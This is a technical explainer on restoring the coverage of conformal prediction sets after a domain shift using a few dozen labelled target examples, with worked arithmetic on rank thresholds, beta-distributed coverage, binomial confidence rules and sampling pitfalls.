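# Recalibrating conformal predictors with a few labelled examples from a new domain

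## Why a conformal predictor loses coverage in a new domain and what new labels can repair

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that expresses a model's uncertainty by returning a set of candidate answers, called a prediction set, instead of a single answer. It sizes these sets so that they contain the right answer at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. This rate is called coverage. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik described an early form of the method in 1998, and it has since spread through machine learning because it works on top of any model, however complicated or inaccurate.

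Conformal prediction relies on the assumption that the labelled examples used to set the size of the prediction sets resemble the cases that come afterwards. This assumption may fail when a hospital adopts a classifier built and calibrated on another hospital's images, and sets with a nominal coverage of 90% may then contain the right answer far less often. Hospitals and other such users can often label some of their own cases, though perhaps only a few dozen, and the practical question is how much of the lost coverage a sample of that size can restore.

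### From a model to a prediction set

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which trains the model and calibrates the prediction sets on separate data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) describe the procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The trained model stays fixed, and the user chooses a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is higher when a candidate answer y is a worse fit for an input x according to the model. For a classifier that outputs a probability for each class, the score can be one minus the probability of class y. For a model that predicts a quantity, it is usually the distance between y and the prediction.

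Next the user takes N labelled examples not used in training and computes the score of the true answer for each. The threshold is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these N calibration scores, where 1 − α is the target coverage and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set for a new input contains every candidate answer whose score is at most the threshold.

In an invented example, a team has built a classifier in one setting, the source domain, and wants 90% coverage, so α is 0.1. It has N = 1,000 labelled source examples for calibration. Since 1,001 × 0.9 is 900.9, which rounds up to 901, the threshold is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 scores. If that score is 0.85, each prediction set contains every class to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15. An easy image might get a set of one class, and a blurred image a set of four.

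The guarantee behind this recipe comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose the 1,000 calibration examples and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite pool. If no scores are tied, the score of the next case's true answer is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking of all the scores. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when that score is at most the 901st smallest calibration score, which has probability 901/1,001, just over 90%. In general, the probability is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(N + 1).

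The argument does not depend on the quality of the model or the origin of its training data. If the scores are no better than noise, the sets still reach 90% coverage but are too large to be useful. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) states that, once the model is fixed, only the calibration examples and the test case have to be exchangeable with one another. The model can therefore be trained on data from anywhere, as long as the calibration data match the cases it is used on.

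### What a change of domain breaks

The team moves its classifier to a new setting, the target domain, and keeps the old threshold. The score of a new case comes from a different distribution than the 1,000 source scores, so its rank among them is no longer equally likely to be any of the 1,001 possible ranks. About 90% of source scores lie at or below the threshold, but the share of target scores that do can be different. Coverage in the target domain equals that share. Suppose it is 78% in the invented case. The sets then miss the right answer 22% of the time, more than twice the intended rate. The team can't calculate the 78% from the data it already has, because that requires target cases with known answers.

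Coverage can fall even if the classifier works as well as before on each kind of case. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a disease classifier for MRI scans that is calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, then used where 5% of patients are infants. If one group tends to produce higher scores, the changed mix alone shifts the score distribution. Changes in disease frequency have the same effect, and Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, consider this kind of shift easier to overlook. They resampled a test set of tissue images so that only the class frequencies changed, and the coverage guarantee failed.

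The loss of coverage ranges from slight to severe. *KMM-CP* (2026), a paper on correcting for shifted inputs, compares random splits of molecular data with splits by molecular fingerprint, a coded summary of a molecule's structure. It measures the gap between target and observed coverage, averaged over targets from 50% to 90%. Splitting by fingerprint instead of at random widened the gap from 1.2 to 8.4 percentage points on the AMES dataset, from 0.4 to 18.3 on HIV, and from 3.5 to 45.8 on BBB-Martins. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, trained classifiers on standard image collections, then altered the appearance of the test images and added noise. On handwritten digits, with a target of 80%, the source threshold covered 72% of cases at the mildest of three noise levels and 24% at the strongest.

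A shift can also push coverage too high, leaving intervals wider than necessary. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the new domain contained more low-noise inputs, and intervals with a 90% target covered 94.6% of cases. Recalibrating on the new distribution brought coverage back to 90.0% and cut the half-width from 2.51 to 2.13.

Because labels cost money, several methods try to do without them. Siahkali and colleagues analyse pseudo-labels, which treat the model's own predictions on target inputs as true answers. They can bound the loss of coverage only by assuming that class frequencies stay the same and that inputs within each class move a limited distance. In *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, Doula (2026) learns a map from source to target inputs using unlabelled pairs, such as the same scene from an old and a new sensor. This method assumes that the mismatch visible in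 the model's confidence is about as large as the mismatch in the true scores. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Doula also proves that a label-free method with valid coverage for every possible link between target inputs and answers must, in the worst case, return sets that contain on average at least a share 1 − α of all possible answers. Unlabelled inputs also cannot determine a separate threshold for each class, according to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026).

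### What labelled target examples restore

With labels from the target domain, the team needs no assumption about how the two domains are related. It collects n labelled target examples, scores them with the old model and score function, and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the new threshold. If these examples are exchangeable with future target cases, the rank argument applies to the n + 1 target scores, and coverage is again at least 1 − α for any n and any shift. The team retrains nothing and no longer needs the 1,000 source examples. For example, with n = 50 and α = 0.1, 51 × 0.9 is 45.9, so the new threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 scores, and the probability that the next set contains the right answer is 46/51, or 90.2%.

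Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to detect tumour tissue on slide images from three clinics in the CAMELYON17 collection and applied them to images from two others. Coverage fell below the target at the new clinics and returned to it after recalibration on 1,000 images from them. Siahkali and colleagues set thresholds using true labels from the new domain, and coverage stayed between 79.6% and 80.5%, against a target of 80%, in all nine combinations of dataset and noise level that they tabulate.

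Both experiments drew their labelled examples fairly from the target data, which may not be possible in a real deployment. Mehrtens and colleagues cut their images from only 50 whole slides with annotated tumour regions, which came from five clinics. A random 1,000 of these image patches are exchangeable with the other patches from the same slides, but they may not be exchangeable with patches from next month's patients. A clinic that labels 50 patches from two slides also has much less information than 50 independent patches would provide. The sample is also unrepresentative if staff label the clearest cases first, or gather equal numbers of each disease when the diseases are not equally common. Recalibration can work however large the shift between source and target is, but the labelled sample has to be a fair draw from the cases on which the predictor will run.

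Recalibration also leaves the model unchanged. It can only add candidate answers to the prediction sets until enough sets contain the right one. For the digit images with the strongest noise, Siahkali and colleagues needed sets averaging 5.5 of the ten digits to get back to 80% coverage. Sets that large correctly reflect that the classifier has largely stopped working, but they are little help in reading the digit. In a task with two classes, such as tumour or no tumour, the only way to enlarge a set of one is to include both.

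When the number of labels n is so small that ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is larger than n, no calibration score has the required rank, so the threshold becomes infinite. Every prediction set then contains all possible answers, which gives 100% coverage but makes the predictor useless. At a 90% target, this happens with fewer than nine labels.

### Three meanings of coverage

The 90.2% in the example is an average over possible samples of 50, but the team will draw only one sample and use the threshold it gives. If that sample happens to contain too few hard cases, the threshold will be too low, and later prediction sets will miss the true label too often. The literature therefore distinguishes several notions of coverage.

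The rank argument guarantees only marginal coverage, which is the average over test cases and over all the calibration samples that might have been drawn. If a thousand hospitals with the same patient population each labelled 50 of their own cases, set their own threshold and then treated one further patient, about 902 of those patients would have the right diagnosis in their prediction set.

Calibration-conditional coverage is the coverage of the threshold obtained from one particular calibration sample. One of the thousand hospitals might get a threshold that covers 85% of its future patients, while its neighbour gets one that covers 94%. For independent draws without ties, this coverage follows a beta distribution, a bell-like curve on the range from 0 to 1 that narrows slowly as the sample grows. Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 88% to 92% for 1,000 calibration examples.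 With 50 examples, the spread is much wider. About 43% of calibration samples produce a threshold with coverage below 90%, and about 11% produce one below 85%. Fewer than 1% produce one below the 78% coverage of the old source threshold. The 50 labels are therefore very likely to improve coverage in this case, but quite likely to leave it below the 90% target.

Opinions differ on how useful the marginal guarantee is at such sizes. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) treats it as uninformative about the coverage that a single predictor will achieve, and proposes a corrected threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the stronger guarantee that such corrections aim for, in which the user picks a small probability δ and the threshold's coverage is at least 1 − α with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. This guarantee requires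 a more cautious threshold and therefore larger prediction sets. It also requires independent draws, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that the distribution of a sample's scores approaches the true one. A user who will calibrate once and then serve one hospital for years has good reason to want the stronger guarantee, while someone who recalibrates every week on fresh labels can rely more on the marginal one, which averages over calibration samples.

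Class-conditional coverage means coverage at the target rate for each true class separately. Mehrtens and colleagues show how it can fail on HAM10K, a collection of skin images with seven conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for the other six classes, including melanoma. Prediction sets for melanoma patients therefore included melanoma less often than the overall figure suggested. This failure can occur without a change of domain, and ordinary recalibration on target labels does not remove it, because a single threshold for all classes can offset undercoverage in one class with overcoverage in another.

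The standard remedy sets a threshold for each class using only that class's examples, so it needs many labels. Fifty labels spread evenly over seven skin conditions give about seven per class, too few for a finite threshold at a 90% target.

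## How many labelled examples a coverage guarantee needs

The number of labels determines whether a finite threshold exists and how far its coverage is likely to stray from the target. Both follow from the beta distribution mentioned above. For independent draws and continuous scores, this distribution is the same for every model, score function and shift between domains, so a team can work out what to expect from 20 or 200 labels before collecting any.

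### The distribution of coverage

Let F(t) be the coverage of a threshold t, which is the share of target cases whose true answer has a score of at most t. If scores are continuous, F converts the score of a random target case into a number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, much as a percentile rank does. The n calibration scores become n independent uniform numbers in the same order. The ordinary threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, so its coverage has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers.

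That number lies below a level t when at least k of the n draws lie below t. Each draw does so with probability t, which gives a binomial sum:

P(coverage < t) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) tʲ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n draws. The sum is the distribution function of the beta distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k), which has mean m = k/(n + 1) and variance m(1 − m)/(n + 2). Angelopoulos and Bates credit the result to Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), although statisticians had worked on closely related problems since the 1940s.

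With nine labels and a 90% target, k is 9, so the threshold is the largest score. Its coverage is below 90% when all nine scores fall in the lower 90% of the target distribution. This happens with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The table gives the same calculation for larger samples.

| Labels n | Threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 80% |
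|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th score | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 39% | 13% |
| 20 | 19th | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 39% | 7% |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 43% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 45% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 451st | 90.0% | 1.3 points | 48% | below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 48% | below 0.01% |

The chance that coverage falls below the 90% target rises towards one half as the number of labels n grows, because the distribution of coverage becomes more symmetric. With few labels, a minority of samples give very low coverage, so most of the others must land above 90% to keep the average there. More labels also make the shortfalls smaller. Coverage falls below 80% in about one sample in eight at n = 9, and in about one in 400 at n = 100. With 50 labels, coverage lies between about 83% and 96% for nine samples in ten.

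Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. They also tabulate the sample sizes that keep coverage within a chosen distance of 90% with probability 90%. Under the beta distribution, staying within five points takes roughly 100 labels, within one point 2,500, and within half a point 10,000. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the distance takes about four times as many labels. Their advice suits a team that holds back part of a large dataset, but it is much harder to follow in a new domain where an expert has to label each case. There, the first few dozen labels bring most of the improvement.

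All of these figures describe the long-run coverage of a threshold. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, points out that the coverage measured on a test set varies with both the calibration examples and the test cases drawn. The number of labels needed to verify coverage therefore has to be calculated separately.

### How far average coverage can exceed the target

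Marginal coverage equals the mean k/(n + 1). Rounding (n + 1)(1 − α) up to the whole number k adds less than 1, so marginal coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1). With 50 labels this limit is 2 percentage points, and the actual excess is 0.2.

In very small samples, average coverage can be well above the target, and the excess jumps as n changes. At a 90% target, 18 labels give k = 18 and an average coverage of 18/19, or 94.7%. With 19 labels, k is still 18, so the threshold becomes the second-largest score and average coverage drops to 18/20, or 90%. A team with 18 labels that finds its prediction sets too large therefore has good reason to label one more case.

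The "+ 1" in the formula also matters at these sizes. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* analyses the case without it, where a user takes the ⌈n(1 − α)⌉-th score. With 50 labels that is the 45th score, which gives an average coverage of 45/51, or 88.2%. Many quantile routines do this by default, so an implementation that uses them unchanged loses almost two percentage points of coverage.

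Tied scores never push average coverage below the target, but they can push it above the upper limit. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, therefore state that limit only for scores that are almost surely distinct. For example, if the score is the position of the true class in the model's ranking, it has only a few possible values, and the smallest threshold that reaches 90% coverage might give 97%. Angelopoulos and Bates note that random tie-breaking restores the limit, though practitioners usually skip it.

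### The smallest samples that work

The ordinary rule gives a finite threshold only when n ≥ (1 − α)/α, so it needs at least nine labels for 90% coverage and 99 for 99% coverage.

A calibration-conditional guarantee needs more labels. The most cautious finite threshold is the largest of the n scores. Its coverage falls below 1 − α when every score lies in the lower 1 − α share of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The guarantee therefore requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. At a 90% target and δ = 0.05, 28 labels are too few, since 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052, but 29 are enough.

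| Target coverage | Labels for a marginal guarantee | Labels for a guarantee with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

For these targets the stronger guarantee needs about three times as many labels. The factor comes mostly from the natural logarithm of 1/δ, which is 3.0 at δ = 0.05. Because the logarithm grows slowly, extra confidence requires fairly few additional labels. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% at a 90% coverage target increases the minimum from 29 labels to 44, while raising the target from 90% to 99% multiplies the minimum by about ten.

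No distribution-free method that sets its threshold at one of the calibration scores can work with fewer labels than these minimums, because it cannot set a threshold above the largest score. A user with 15 labels who needs 95% confidence has to accept a lower target, use information from another source or return every possible answer. If a team wants the guarantee to hold for each class, each class needs the minimum number of labels, so the total grows with the number of classes.

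### The binomial rule for the stronger guarantee

With more than the minimum number of labels, the team can usually use the binomial sum above to choose a less cautious threshold than the largest score. For each rank r, the probability that a threshold at the r-th smallest score has coverage below 1 − α equals the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at least r. The team picks the smallest r for which this probability is at most δ.

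The sum is easier to compute by counting "high" scores, meaning those in the upper 10% of the target distribution. The number of high scores among 50 independent scores follows a binomial distribution with 50 trials and probability 0.1. Coverage of the r-th score falls below 90% when at most 50 − r scores are high.

- For the 50th score, the sample must contain no high scores, which has probability 0.5%.
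- For the 49th, it must contain at most one, which has probability 3.4%.
- For the 48th, it must contain at most two, which has probability 11.2%.

At δ = 0.05 the answer is the 49th score, three places above the 46th that the ordinary rule takes.

Vovk proved that this rule is valid for split conformal prediction, and called the property training-conditional validity. His version keeps the ordinary threshold formula and lowers its error level until the binomial condition holds. For 50 labels, the error level drops from 10% to 2/51, or 3.9%. He also showed that for continuous scores the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so no lower rank would work. With ties it is still sufficient. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, trace such guarantees to the "tolerance limits" of Wilks (1941) and Wald (1943), who wanted a range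 containing a given share of a population with a given confidence. Machine-learning papers usually call these guarantees PAC, for "probably approximately correct".

A simpler alternative to the exact rule applies the ordinary rule at an error level of α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expectation. Vovk calls the result somewhat crude, and it is useless at small n. With 50 labels and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.17, which is more than the entire allowed error of 0.10, and the formula first gives a finite threshold at 170 labels. With 1,000 labels, it uses the 940th score, while the exact rule uses the 916th. There is little reason to use the simpler formula for calibration, since the exact rule's binomial sum takes one line of code.

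Because ranks are whole numbers, the exact rule changes in steps. At a 90% target and 95% confidence, the threshold is the largest score for 29 to 45 labels, the second largest from 46 and the third largest from 61. Average coverage and set size drop at each step, then rise gradually until the next. Average coverage is 97.8% with 45 labels, 95.7% with 46 and 96.7% with 60. A team that can collect about 45 labels would therefore benefit from reaching 46, while a team that already has 50 would gain nothing from adding only eight more.

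### What the guarantee costs in set size

The higher threshold admits more candidate answers. Suppose the 46th score in the invented example is 0.93 and the 49th is 0.98. The ordinary threshold then admits every class with a predicted probability of at least 0.07, and the higher one admits every class with at least 0.02. On a hard image, that could add several classes to the set.

Average coverage measures the drawback of the higher threshold in a way that does not depend on the model. It rises from 90.2% with the 46th of 50 scores as the threshold to 96.1% with the 49th. The team asked for 90% but gets about 96% on average, because a threshold whose coverage rarely falls below 90% must usually have coverage well above that.

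How much larger the sets become depends on the model's errors. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees* simulates a convenient case, a model that predicts a number with normally distributed errors. For this case, the last column of the table compares the interval widths that correspond to the two rules' average coverage, at a 90% target and 95% confidence.

| Labels n | Ordinary rule | Binomial rule | Average coverage, ordinary | Average coverage, binomial | Extra width |
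|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27th score | 29th score | 90.0% | 96.7% | 29% |
| 50 | 46th | 49th | 90.2% | 96.1% | 25% |
| 100 | 91st | 96th | 90.1% | 95.0% | 19% |
| 500 | 451st | 462nd | 90.0% | 92.2% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 916th | 90.0% | 91.5% | 5% |

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the adjustment to the error level shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. At 95% confidence, the extra average coverage is close to 1.64 × √(α(1 − α)/n) once n reaches about 100, so quadrupling the labels roughly halves it. With 1,000 labels, the stronger guarantee requires little extra coverage, so there is not much reason to go without it. With 50, it requires enough that either guarantee could be a reasonable choice.

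The interval widens more when large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. If error sizes follow an exponential distribution, for example, moving from the 46th to the 49th score widens the interval by about 39%, compared with 25% for normal errors. A new domain may well produce heavy tails like this, because a model can be badly wrong on some unfamiliar inputs. In classification, unlike regression, the number of classes limits how large the prediction set can get.

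A threshold near the top of the sample is also sensitive to labelling mistakes. A mislabelled case usually gets a high score, because the model gives the wrong label a low probability. If one of 50 cases is mislabelled, it will often have the highest score, and the threshold, which is the 49th score, will then be the largest among the correctly labelled cases. With 29 labels, the threshold would be the mislabelled score itself. Correctly labelled cases keep their coverage either way, but the prediction sets may be far larger than necessary. Having a second expert check the few highest-scoring examples before calibration is worthwhile, provided they correct only real errors and don't discard cases for being difficult.

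### Later corrections for small samples

Two recent proposals address small calibration sets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees* (2025), written for engineers who replace slow simulations with fast models, describes a method in which the user sets a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence level, then searches for the rank at which the beta distribution meets both. In *Conformal Tradeoffs*, Zwart (2026) calls his version the small-sample beta correction (SSBC). The ordinary rule can only use error levels of the form u/(n + 1), where u is a whole number, and SSBC selects the largest u for which the probability of low coverage is at most δ.

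For the same number of labels, coverage and confidence, the two methods return the same threshold as the binomial rule. With 50 labels, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, SSBC selects u = 2, an error level of 2/51, and the 2025 method selects rank 49. The binomial sum and the beta distribution function are equal, so the methods differ only in their notation and accompanying advice. Neither reduces the number of labels needed, so a user who has implemented the binomial rule correctly gains nothing by switching.

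The main-text equation for the rank in the 2025 method sets the probability of low coverage equal to the confidence level, when it should equal one minus that level. With 50 labels, the equation as printed selects the 42nd score, which gives coverage below 90% in 94% of samples. The related formula in the appendix has the right form.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees* recommends asking for a weaker guarantee when the prediction sets are too large. With 50 labels and a minimum coverage of 90%, lowering the confidence from 95% to 80% moves the threshold from the 49th score to the 48th. Keeping 95% confidence but lowering the minimum coverage to 85% moves it to the 47th, which gives an average coverage of 92.2%. The same arithmetic applies to a threshold already in use. The ordinary rule picks the 46th of 50 scores, and that threshold covers at least 82.6% of cases with 95% confidence. Reporting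 this figure beside the 90% average gives a hospital's clinicians a much better idea of the coverage they are relying on.

Zwart warns against treating such a comparison as a certificate. His exact guarantees hold for a rule fixed in advance, and he uses sweeps over many settings only for planning. If a team tries several combinations of coverage and confidence on the same 50 scores and keeps the one with the most attractive sets, its choice depends on the sample, so the stated confidence no longer applies. The team should choose the target coverage and δ before looking at the scores.

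### A Bayesian reading of the same numbers

The statements so far concern all the samples a team might have drawn. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, object that a user has one sample and wants to know what it implies. In their approach, the sorted calibration scores divide the target distribution into n + 1 pieces, whose unknown probabilities jointly follow a Dirichlet distribution that treats all possible divisions as equally likely. If the threshold is the 46th of 50 scores, the miscoverage is the total probability of the top five pieces, which follows the same beta distribution as before.

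The approach also applies to measures other than coverage. Suppose a tumour-outlining model has a loss equal to the share of the tumour it misses, with a worst possible value of B. The method sorts the losses from the calibration cases, adds B at the end, and takes a weighted sum using random weights that sum to one. Repeating the draw many times gives a distribution that errs on the cautious side for the true expected loss, whatever prior beliefs the user holds about the target data.

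The mean of this distribution reproduces both the ordinary conformal rule and conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to losses that never rise as the prediction set grows. Snell and Griffiths argue that the mean alone leaves out too much information. In one of their examples, risk control estimates an expected loss of 0.45 when the true value is 0.50, while one draw from their distribution gives 0.58. They propose choosing a threshold for which most of the distribution, say 95%, lies below the permitted loss.

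For plain coverage, this remedy gives the same threshold as the binomial rule, so a team with 50 labels still takes the 49th score. The 95% now describes belief about this particular threshold, however. The remedy's practical advantage is for graded losses, where the binomial count doesn't apply. It can also use prior knowledge about the target domain, which could reduce the cautious margin, but the guarantee would then depend on that knowledge being correct.

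### When the label counts no longer apply

The calculations assume that the team fixes the model and the score before it sees the calibration labels. A team with few labels may want to use all of them for both retraining and calibration. Full conformal prediction does this by refitting the model for every candidate answer. It keeps its marginal guarantee but may lose the calibration-conditional one. Bian and Barber describe the worst case, in which 90% of samples give complete coverage and the other 10% give none, so the average is still 90%. They prove that, without further assumptions, a situation close to this cannot be ruled out for full conformal prediction or for jackknife+, which refits the model with each example left out in turn.

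The proof builds an artificial learning algorithm, and at a 90% target its bound is informative only with tens of thousands of examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the score function in their version as highly degenerate and expect many practical methods to behave better. The title of a later paper states one sufficient condition: *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023). Stability here means, roughly, that removing one training example barely changes the model's predictions. A large network fine-tuned on 50 cases may not be stable in this sense.

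Bian and Barber prove a guarantee for CV+, which divides the data into K groups of m examples and refits the model without each group in turn. With probability 1 − δ, miscoverage is at most 2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m). For 50 labels in five groups, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 1.16, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Reducing the square-root term to 0.1 takes more than 900 examples per group. A team with a few dozen labels that needs a calibration-conditional guarantee therefore has to keep its calibration labels out of training. The 29 labels in the table are all labels that were not used in training.

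## Setting a new threshold from target labels alone

Target-only recalibration replaces only the threshold. The arithmetic is short, so a team is more likely to lose the guarantee through decisions made before the calculation. A safe order is to fix the model and the score, draw the cases to label, label them, choose the guarantee, compute the threshold, and write down n, α and δ.

### Fixing the model and the score

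The rank argument requires a score function that treats the labelled cases and the next case alike. The team can ensure this by fixing everything that affects a score, including the model's weights, the input preprocessing and any constants in the formula, before it sees a target label.

Choosing a score after computing thresholds on the target labels lowers coverage. Suppose the team has 50 labels and two scores that work equally well. It computes a threshold for each and keeps the score with the smaller prediction sets, which is usually the one whose threshold happened to be low. If the two thresholds vary independently, the chosen score has an average coverage of about 88%, against 90.2% for a score fixed in advance. With ten such scores, the average drops to about 83%. Thresholds for scores built on the same model vary together, so the real loss will be smaller, but coverage will still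 fall.

*Beyond Heuristics*, a paper on predicting chemical properties, notes that the choice of score affects only the size of the sets. For models that predict a quantity, *Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity* (2024) compares three kinds of score on small datasets: the plain distance between prediction and answer, that distance divided by an estimate of how hard the case is, and a score based on predicted quantiles. The plain distance is the simplest, but it gives every case an interval of the same width.

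A score that adapts to difficulty is more useful after a change of domain. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets with a 95% target. Under the harshest shift, a deep ensemble (several separately trained networks whose disagreement widens the interval) covered only 60% of cases on average. Its wider intervals still went with larger errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, compared with about zero for intervals of constant width and 0.22 to 0.23 for two methods based on decision trees. They suggest that rescaling the ensemble's intervals with target errors could recover coverage and keep this ordering, but they did not try it. *KnowTox*, which describes a tool for predicting toxic effects, reports that a score adjusted for each compound's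 nearest neighbours improved coverage on a company's own compounds.

The team can compare scores on source data without invalidating the coverage guarantee, but it may learn little about how they will perform in the new domain. In the engineering benchmark, settings that improved intervals on source validation data also tended to improve them on new data from the same domain. Under the harshest shift, the correlation between the improvement on source validation data and the improvement on shifted data was only 0.04.

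### Drawing and labelling the cases

If the new site has a backlog of unlabelled cases, the team can draw n of them at random and label them. The guarantee then covers the rest of the backlog exactly, and future cases as far as they resemble the backlog. Without a backlog, the team can label each arriving case with a fixed probability, say one in ten, until it has the planned number. The sample then spans different weekdays, staff and devices. Labelling the first 50 arrivals is faster, but it gives a fair sample only if those days are typical.

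The team should fix n, the number of target labels, in advance. If it keeps adding labels until the prediction sets look small enough, it stops when the threshold happens to be low.

The labels have to follow the same standard the team will later use to judge the predictions. If a hospital confirms diagnoses by biopsy but calibrates on a radiologist's quick readings, the threshold covers the readings but may cover the biopsy results less often. Hiding the model's output from the labellers also helps, because an expert who sees a confident suggestion may lean towards it, which makes the true answer's score look lower than it is. Cases on which experts disagree should stay in the sample with the best available ruling, because such cases will also occur in use.

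### Computing and recording the threshold

The choice between the marginal and calibration-conditional guarantees depends on how long the team will use the threshold and how many labels it can collect. Once the team has chosen α, and δ if it wants the stronger guarantee, the sample size determines which ranked score to use as the threshold.

Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, state the marginal rule in a form that is easy to code correctly. The user appends an infinite score to the n calibration scores and takes the 1 − α quantile of the longer list, meaning the smallest value for which at least a share 1 − α of the list is less than or equal to it. At a 90% target, this again gives the 46th smallest of 50 scores, and it gives the infinite score when there are fewer than nine labels.

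The record should give n, α, δ if used, the rank, the threshold, the model version, the dates of the sample, how the team drew it and any cases they left out. A later reader can work out the whole distribution of coverage from n and the rank alone, and can see from the dates and exclusions which future cases the guarantee covers.

### Interpolation when the sample is tiny

A threshold set from n scores can give only n + 1 levels of average coverage. With four labels, these levels are 20 percentage points apart. The ordinary rule rounds up to the next level. With 18 labels and a 90% target, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 17.1, so the rule takes the 18th score and average coverage is 94.7%.

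An interpolated quantile uses the fraction, placing the threshold one tenth of the way from the 17th score to the 18th. If target scores spread evenly between those two values, average coverage is exactly 90%. Johansson and colleagues proposed interpolating between calibration scores in *Handling Small Calibration Sets in Mondrian Inductive Conformal Regressors* (2015). "Mondrian" predictors set a separate threshold for each group of cases, so each group may have few examples.

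*Modifications to p-Values of Conformal Predictors* (Carlsson, Ahlberg and colleagues, 2015) treats the same problem through p-values. The conformal p-value of a candidate answer is (c + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores and c is how many of them are at least as high as the candidate's. The prediction set contains every candidate whose p-value exceeds α. With four labels no p-value can be lower than 0.2, so a 90% set excludes nothing. The paper presents two modified p-values that approach the original one as n grows. One of them, the interpolated p-value, gave error rates close to the intended ones in the paper's numerical experiments.

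Fisch and colleagues class both proposals as heuristics without finite-sample guarantees. The rank argument uses only the order of the scores, and every order is equally likely whatever the distribution. An interpolated threshold also depends on the distances between scores, which vary with the distribution. If a classifier is often confidently wrong in a new domain, many scores lie just below 1, near the top of the gap, and an interpolated threshold is too low to include them.

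The possible shortfall in average coverage, however, is small. A threshold interpolated at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the sorted scores is never below the score at that position rounded down, so average coverage is at least ⌊(n + 1)(1 − α)⌋/(n + 1). For 18 labels this is 17/19, or 89.5%. The default quantile in common numerical software is worse because it interpolates at position 1 + (n − 1)(1 − α). With 18 labels this is position 16.3, and average coverage is about 86% for evenly spread scores.

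With fewer than nine labels, a 90% target needs a threshold above the largest score, so interpolation works only if the score has a known maximum. A team with five labels has two other options. It can use the largest score and report the coverage this guarantees on average, which is 5/6, or 83.3%. It can also randomise, using the largest score for 60% of cases and returning every possible answer for the other 40%, which gives 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 = 90% exactly. Two patients with identical scans may then get different sets, which few clinics would accept. The largest of five scores also has a 17% chance of covering less than 70% of cases, so any of these thresholds is a stopgap until more labels arrive.

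### Samples that break the guarantee

A convenience sample contains the cases that were easiest to obtain. A clinic might use patients whose files already hold a confirmed diagnosis, and these tend to be the clear cases. Suppose clear cases make up 80% of the stream and the sample contains only those. A threshold that covers 90% of clear cases but 50% of the others covers 82% overall. This shortfall is not visible in the calibration scores, which look good. A mismatch may show up as lower model confidence and larger prediction sets on the unlabelled stream than on the labelled sample. The team can check for this without labelling more cases, but the check catches only differences that are visible in the inputs.

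Teams sometimes label the cases on which the model is least certain, because those labels are the most useful for retraining. Calibrating on these cases usually sets the threshold too high and makes the prediction sets too large. It can also set the threshold too low. In a two-class task, the model gives each class a probability near one half in the uncertain cases, so the true class scores between, say, 0.4 and 0.6, and the sample contains no confident mistakes. If the model gives the true class less than 10% in 15% of target cases, a threshold of at most 0.6 excludes the true class in all of those cases, and coverage cannot exceed 85%.

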